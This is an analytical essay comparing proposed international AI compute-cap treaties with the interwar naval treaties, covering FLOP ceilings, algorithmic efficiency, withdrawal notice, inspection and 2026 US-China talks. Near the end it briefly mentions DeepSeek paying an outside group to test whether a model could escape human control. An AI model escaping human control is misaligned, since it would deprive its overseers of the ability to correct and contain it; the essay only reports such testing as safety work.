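The treaties of the last century limited armed forces by counting ships, soldiers and tanks. Two draft treaties would limit AI by counting arithmetic operations. Developers train an AI model by using computers to adjust billions of numbers inside it until its answers improve. The usual measure of that work is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single addition or multiplication. A compute cap limits the computing power that a party may own or use to train AI systems.

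### Ceilings and ratios

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposed that all countries ban AI systems that take more than 10²⁴ FLOP to develop and regulate those above 10²¹. The parties would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the cap. Miotti expected the cap to fall over time, because better methods get more out of the same computation.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose the same cap in a much more detailed draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They want to stop anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at every mental task, until researchers know how to do it safely. They think this could take decades. The parties would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, and American and Chinese inspectors would have to approve any run between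 10²² and 10²⁴. The cap is below what companies have already done, since the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about three times as much computation. As a precedent for such a limit, Scher and colleagues cite the Washington Treaty, which listed by name the capital ships its parties had to scrap.

Both drafts set the same ceiling for every country, so neither is a ratio treaty. A ratio treaty for AI would give each country its own share of computing power, such as five units for the United States and three for China. The closest naval parallel to a common cap is the Second London Treaty of 1936, which limited the size of each ship but not the number. In Scher and colleagues' draft, the rules on AI chips mostly cover where the chips are and what they are used for, so a country with ten times as many chips as its rival could still run ten times as many copies of the permitted models.

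A long pause under a common cap would therefore prevent the training of the most powerful models without freezing the balance of power. This matters little if the purpose is to prevent a model that nobody can control, but it matters more if governments want time to deliberate without losing ground to each other, since the country that made more chips would keep gaining. To prevent that, they would have to agree on each country's share of chips as well as a cap on training.

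### What to count

In 1921 the Americans and Japanese disagreed about whether to count half-built battleships. Governments negotiating over AI chips would have a similar argument about chips a country has ordered but not received, and a new one about chips it rents. In November 2026 the U.S. Commerce Department tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips, including those in overseas data centres that Chinese customers can rent, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). If a Chinese company trains a model on American-owned chips in a third country, a treaty could plausibly count the computation toward any of the three countries' totals.

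Even a perfect count of chips would leave out algorithms, the methods by which a model learns. Suppose two countries hold their computing power at 5:3, the Washington ratio. The leader's algorithms double in efficiency every year and the follower's triple. After t years, their effective computing power is

5 × 2ᵗ for the leader and 3 × 3ᵗ for the follower.

The two countries draw level when (3/2)ᵗ = 5/3, which gives t = ln(5/3)/ln(3/2) ≈ 1.26 years, or about 15 months. After three years the follower is ahead by 81 to 40, although neither country has added a chip or broken the treaty.

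These rates are illustrative but plausible. According to research that Scher and colleagues cite, the computation needed to reach a given level of ability has fallen about threefold a year. The doubtful assumption is that the follower would improve faster than the leader for years. It could catch up by copying, but to get past the leader it would have to invent something the leader did not have. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, uses an estimate that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. If that whole lead came from better algorithms, and efficiency tripled every year, it would make each American chip 1.9 times as effective. A 5:3 ratio in chips would then start as a real advantage of 3.2 to 1, and copying would bring it back to 5:3.

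A single invention can greatly reduce the computation AI needs. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut it by a factor of 7.2. If the follower alone made another discovery of that size, its 5:3 disadvantage would become a 4.3 to 1 advantage. By comparison, building cruisers 10% over their declared weight raised Japan's ratio from 60 to 66%.

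Scher and colleagues therefore want to restrict research as well as chips. Larger training runs could use only techniques on an approved list, and governments would watch for forbidden work through interviews, whistleblowers and spying. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do this research. None of the interwar naval treaties tried to restrict research in this way, and Japanese designers worked on the Yamato class for two years while the limits were still in force.

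*AI Dialogue with China*, a paper from the American think tank R Street Institute, opposes signing limits and argues that AI has no equivalent of tonnage. It says that counting a model's parameters, the numbers inside it, does not track what the model can do. But neither draft treaty would count parameters. The objection is stronger when applied to algorithms, because their improvement makes a measure of AI power lose two-thirds of its meaning every year. Tonnage was also an imperfect measure of fighting strength, but it did not become outdated that quickly.

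### Notice and speed

The Washington Treaty required two years' notice to withdraw, which was useful because navies built ships slowly. Japan did not start building the Yamato until almost three years after giving notice.

AI is changing much faster. METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, measures progress by the time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need to do the tasks that a model completes half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported that time horizons on mostly software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. The table shows how much time horizons would grow during different notice periods if this rate continued.

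| Agreement | Notice of withdrawal | Growth in time horizons |
|---|---|---|
| Washington Treaty, 1922 | 2 years | About 100-fold |
| Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty, 1991 | 6 months | 3.2-fold |
| Conventional forces in Europe, 1990 | 150 days | 2.6-fold |
| Finke's proposal for AI, 2026 | 4 months | 2.2-fold |

A hundredfold increase in time horizon does not make a country stronger in the same proportion. The trend would also slow for countries obeying a compute cap, so the table mainly shows how far a country outside the agreement might get. Even so, few governments would promise to make no progress for two years while an outsider advanced that fast.

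Finke recommends a notice period of four months. He imagines a country outside the agreement that obtains enough chips for a training run at the cap and begins to build a data centre for them. The fastest project so far took about four months, and Finke wants the parties to be free to respond before the outsider finishes. Four months would be short but not unusually so, at the 28th percentile of the notice periods in 86 agreements.

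This reasoning protects the country that wants to leave, but the remaining countries need enough warning to react. Four months may be too short if the leaving country already has its chips, and Scher and colleagues would let countries keep theirs in monitored buildings. A country with 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, each rated at 989 trillion operations a second and running at half that speed, could complete a training run a hundred times larger than the cap in 23 days. The Washington Treaty made a sudden return to the old balance much harder by requiring its parties to scrap their surplus battleships. Scher and colleagues acknowledge the problem and say that rebuilding might take a decade or more if countries dismantled their chips and chip factories. They decided against this to preserve the benefits of existing AI.

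Finke also draws on the Washington Treaty but gets its dates wrong. His appendix has Japan giving notice "at the end of the 24-year period". The treaty lasted less than 15 years, and Japan gave notice less than 13 years after signing, under Article XXIII, which Papers Past reprints. He also cites the treaty's relative success as a reason to have no withdrawal clause if every capable country joins. The treaty is an odd example of this, since it had such a clause and Japan used it.

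Countries might have less need to withdraw from a treaty if they could revise it quickly. The naval powers could change their ratios only by unanimous consent. In Scher and colleagues' draft, the head of a technical body could change the cap immediately if delay posed a security risk, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the United States and China both approved it. This procedure could allow the cap to be changed soon after a new algorithm appeared, but the two countries would have to trust each other not to let a necessary change lapse.

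### Who accepts the smaller number

A common cap sets the same limit for everyone, but the leader gives up more by accepting it. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their agreement would give up America's lead in AI. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, think this is one reason China favours AI arms control, since a country that is behind gains when everyone has to slow down. They also expect China to cheat. In 1934, Britain and the United States similarly objected to the common upper limit Japan proposed, because it would have taken away their lead in ships.

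A ratio would let the United States keep its lead, but China would have to accept a smaller share. The naval record suggests this is possible, since Japan accepted a lower ceiling in 1922 and again in 1930 because its government thought it would do worse in a building race. China might do the same if its leaders expected to fall further behind without a treaty. The U.S. Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, says China's chipmakers are "probably many years behind", according to AsiaOne. Chinese leaders may not agree. If they expect to catch up, a share that looks generous now will look unfair in a few years, so a treaty would need a timetable for raising it.

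Governments could also grant equal status without equal strength, as Simon tried to do in 1934 when he offered Japan equal rights in a preamble. Scher and colleagues' draft does something similar by making the United States and China the first members of a council that decides by consensus, and by letting each veto the technical body's decisions. Equal votes might make an unequal share of chips easier to accept, though Japan rejected Simon's offer.

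Other countries would have more reason to feel inferior. American and Chinese inspectors would have to approve every larger training run in France or India, and either side could refuse. The council could admit new members only if both founders agreed. Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips, but its disputed status would make signing awkward. Scher and colleagues suggest that it declare itself bound by the agreement and accept inspection, as it already does with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

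The United States is already using export controls to try to preserve its lead, without seeking China's consent. The most advanced Nvidia chip that Chinese buyers can get is the H200, and they need a licence for it. Dodge and Hochberg want to extend such controls to software, cloud services and skilled workers. Like the Versailles limits on Germany, the controls depend on constant enforcement by the countries imposing them. Dodge and Hochberg describe several gaps in that enforcement. Singapore charged three men with fraud in 2025 over servers containing restricted chips, and at least eleven Chinese organisations looked for access to such chips through cloud services. Unlike Versailles, the controls do not forbid domestic production, and they give China a strong reason to develop its own chips.

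### What inspectors would learn

Chips are easier to count than algorithms, but there are far more of them than there were battleships. Scher and colleagues would require countries to put every cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips in a declared building. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Each country would have 120 days to find its clusters and hand over a register of the chips, with serial numbers where possible. It would have to update the register at least every 90 days and announce any transfer of chips two weeks in advance.

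A register would show how much computing power a country had but not how the country used it. A developer would therefore have to let the technical body see all its training code and data before any training run above 10²² FLOP. Inspectors could not remove storage devices, but developers would still have reason to worry that an inspector might remember a clever algorithm and use it at home. By contrast, a naval inspector who learned the thickness of a ship's armour still needed a steelworks and several years to copy it.

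Inspection could shift the balance it was supposed to protect. Coe and Vaynman argue that states refuse arms limits when proving compliance would reveal too much, and AI may be a severe case of this problem. The leader has more secrets to lose, and the follower has reason to fear that the leader will use inspections to find its data centres and plan how to disable them. Scher and colleagues accept the risk of leaks and hope that chipmakers will eventually build tamper-resistant monitors into the chips, so that human inspectors need to see less.

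Dodge and Hochberg regard verification as impossible. They point out, in a section they say was largely written by the AI model Claude, that the same model can write a legal brief and draft a phishing campaign. The example is a good objection to a treaty on how countries use AI, but a weaker one to a cap on training, because inspectors would only need to know whether somebody was training a large model. Training one requires thousands of expensive chips in one place or closely linked, and intelligence agencies probably know where most of the largest data centres are. Smaller ones would be harder to find, and they would matter more as algorithms improved. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, then in a little over four years a training run of 10²² FLOP would match a run of 10²⁴ FLOP today. Sixteen H100s could complete the smaller run in about a week.

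### The naval precedent in current debate

The R Street Institute argued against any binding limits on AI in May 2026, the week before President Trump met President Xi in Beijing, though it supported talks and a crisis hotline. Its main historical example is the Washington Treaty. In its account, Japan withdrew in 1934 and began building without restriction, after the other powers had organised their navies around the treaty's rules.

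The record supports only part of R Street's argument. The limits stayed in force for two years after Japan gave notice, as the American government said at the time in a statement hosted on ibiblio. The ratios then ended for every country at once, and the American building laws that followed would have cut Japan's share well below its treaty ratio. The record better supports R Street's point about the rules on individual ships, which still bound Britain, France and the United States when Japan began building the Yamato.

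R Street's other example is the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which the Soviet Union secretly violated on a huge scale. This is a better warning for AI, because a laboratory is easier to hide than a shipyard. But the convention had no inspectors, so the Soviet programme shows the danger of signing a ban without a way to check compliance. The registers and inspections that Scher and colleagues propose are meant to solve that problem.

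Dodge and Hochberg similarly use Versailles to argue that the Allies knew about Germany's violations but imposed no consequences that would have stopped them. This is fair for the 1930s but not for 1921, when a joint threat to occupy the Ruhr got the Allies most of what they wanted. A treaty between the United States and China would be harder to enforce, because neither could occupy part of the other.

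Supporters of a treaty make a more limited claim from history. In a talk, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher said that earlier agreements count against the charge that regulating AI is "totally crazy", but do not show that it would be easy. His draft likewise uses precedents as evidence that governments can adopt such rules, without assuming that the rules will work. The Washington Treaty is good evidence for that claim, since three rival powers scrapped modern warships on schedule.

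Commentators agree more about holding talks than about signing a treaty. Tech Policy Press' *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* argues that cooperation is in America's interest and that experts in both countries already share a general understanding of the dangers and some countermeasures. R Street would not object to such exchanges. McGuire, in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, also wants a narrow dialogue, but expects Beijing to negotiate in bad faith unless Washington also applies maximum pressure through export controls.

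American politicians' views on an agreement with China do not strictly follow party lines. In May 2026 the Republican senator James Lankford told Semafor that the United States and China needed to discuss limits so that there would be "some kind of international agreement". The Democrat Richard Blumenthal doubted that China was a trustworthy partner and feared that it would steal American technology.

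### Where the talks stand

The historian Niall Ferguson, writing for the Hoover Institution in June 2026, saw little sign of an AI arms control agreement between the United States and China (Ferguson 2026). The two governments have since set up a channel for talking about AI but have not announced any limits on the technology.

At a White House summit in September, Trump and Xi agreed to begin a regular dialogue on "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred name for AI. They also agreed on a direct line for reporting serious incidents, but it was unclear what would count as an incident or what each side would have to tell the other (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). Before the next summit, Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US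 and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details. Thorbecke (2026) reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* that China's account of the AI talks was a single line about better communication, preventing security risks and keeping AI under human control. Bessent said that both leaders wanted a human involved in any major military action. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how this would work. The leaders are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

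These announcements set no numerical limits and provide for no inspections. They are closer to the information exchanges in the 1936 naval treaty than to the Washington ratios, though much less demanding. The incident line could still be useful. When Japan refused to disclose its building plans in 1938, its rivals, acting only on suspicion, abandoned their own limit on ship size.

Some of the recent movement has come from Chinese companies. Thorbecke cites an analysis of 857 model releases between 2021 and September 2026, which found that developers published a safety report for only 3.6% of them. Since then, Tencent has published an 81-page report with outside tests of its latest model, and DeepSeek has paid an outside group to test whether one of its models could escape human control. Thorbecke thinks the self-interest of companies and governments may achieve more than an agreement between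 leaders. Voluntary reports can help rivals learn about each other, but they don't restrain a company that decides to move faster.

### Where the comparison breaks down

In 1922 only governments bought battleships, so when they stopped ordering them, the yards stopped building them. Private companies now develop the most advanced American models and sell them to the public, so a government that signed a compute cap would have to impose it on firms with their own investors and plans. Scher and colleagues point out that Congress has imposed treaty limits on private firms before, through laws carrying out the treaties on chemical weapons and ozone-depleting substances. They suggest that the government could also take over chips if it paid the owners. Those owners would have far more to lose than the shipbuilders who hired William Shearer to lobby at Geneva, and more money to spend on lobbying.

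AI also has great civilian value, which battleships lacked. The naval treaties saved taxpayers money, whereas a strict compute cap would give up medicines, software and economic growth that better models might have produced. Inspectors in Germany faced a small version of this problem with factories that could make either fertiliser or gunpowder. Scher and colleagues would allow exceptions for uses such as medical technology and self-driving cars, but each exception would create another boundary to police.

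An AI treaty could be stronger than the naval treaties in one respect, because computing power has both civilian and military uses. Chadefaux's main doubt about arms limits is that they leave economic growth untouched. Computing power may be a source of growth as well as military strength, and a ratio in chips would then limit some of that growth. Such a treaty would be more like the European Coal and Steel Community, which supervised French and German steel, than the Washington Treaty, which limited ships. It would reassure rivals for longer, but fewer governments would sign it because it would limit their growth.

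Superintelligence might also be dangerous to the country that builds it. Miotti (2026), in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, argues that no country has an interest in building AI that could wipe out humanity. Governments that believed this would want a common ban and have little reason to bargain over shares, since a smaller share of an uncontrollable system would be no safer than a larger one. Battleships posed no comparable danger to the navies that built them. A government would not accept this argument for a ban if it thought it could control such a system or expected its rival to build one anyway.

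The last difference is that AI can help to improve AI, whereas a fleet of battleships did not help to design the next fleet. An advantage in AI may therefore compound. Suppose again that a treaty fixes computing power at 5:3, but that AI models now do the research and each country's algorithms improve at a rate proportional to its computing power. If the follower's algorithmic efficiency doubles every year, the leader's grows by a factor of 2^(5/3), or about 3.2, a year. The table compares this case with the earlier example.

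| Leader's effective computing power as a multiple of the follower's | At signing | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follower's algorithms triple yearly, leader's double | 1.67 | 1.11 | 0.74 | 0.49 |
| Both countries' algorithms double yearly | 1.67 | 1.67 | 1.67 | 1.67 |
| Algorithms improve in proportion to computing power | 1.67 | 2.65 | 4.20 | 6.67 |

The treaty ratio is the same in every row. In the last row, a lead that starts at the Washington level grows to almost seven to one within three years, without any cheating. The calculation assumes that research never gets harder and that the follower cannot copy the leader's discoveries. Relaxing either assumption would narrow the gap.

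The two governments would not know in advance which row they were in. If the follower feared it was in the last row, it would face the commitment problem as the declining state, and its best chance to break out or demand better terms would come in the first year. The leader would have the same worry about the first row. Fixing the number of chips could therefore leave both countries afraid of a power shift that neither could measure, while preventing them from responding by building more chips.
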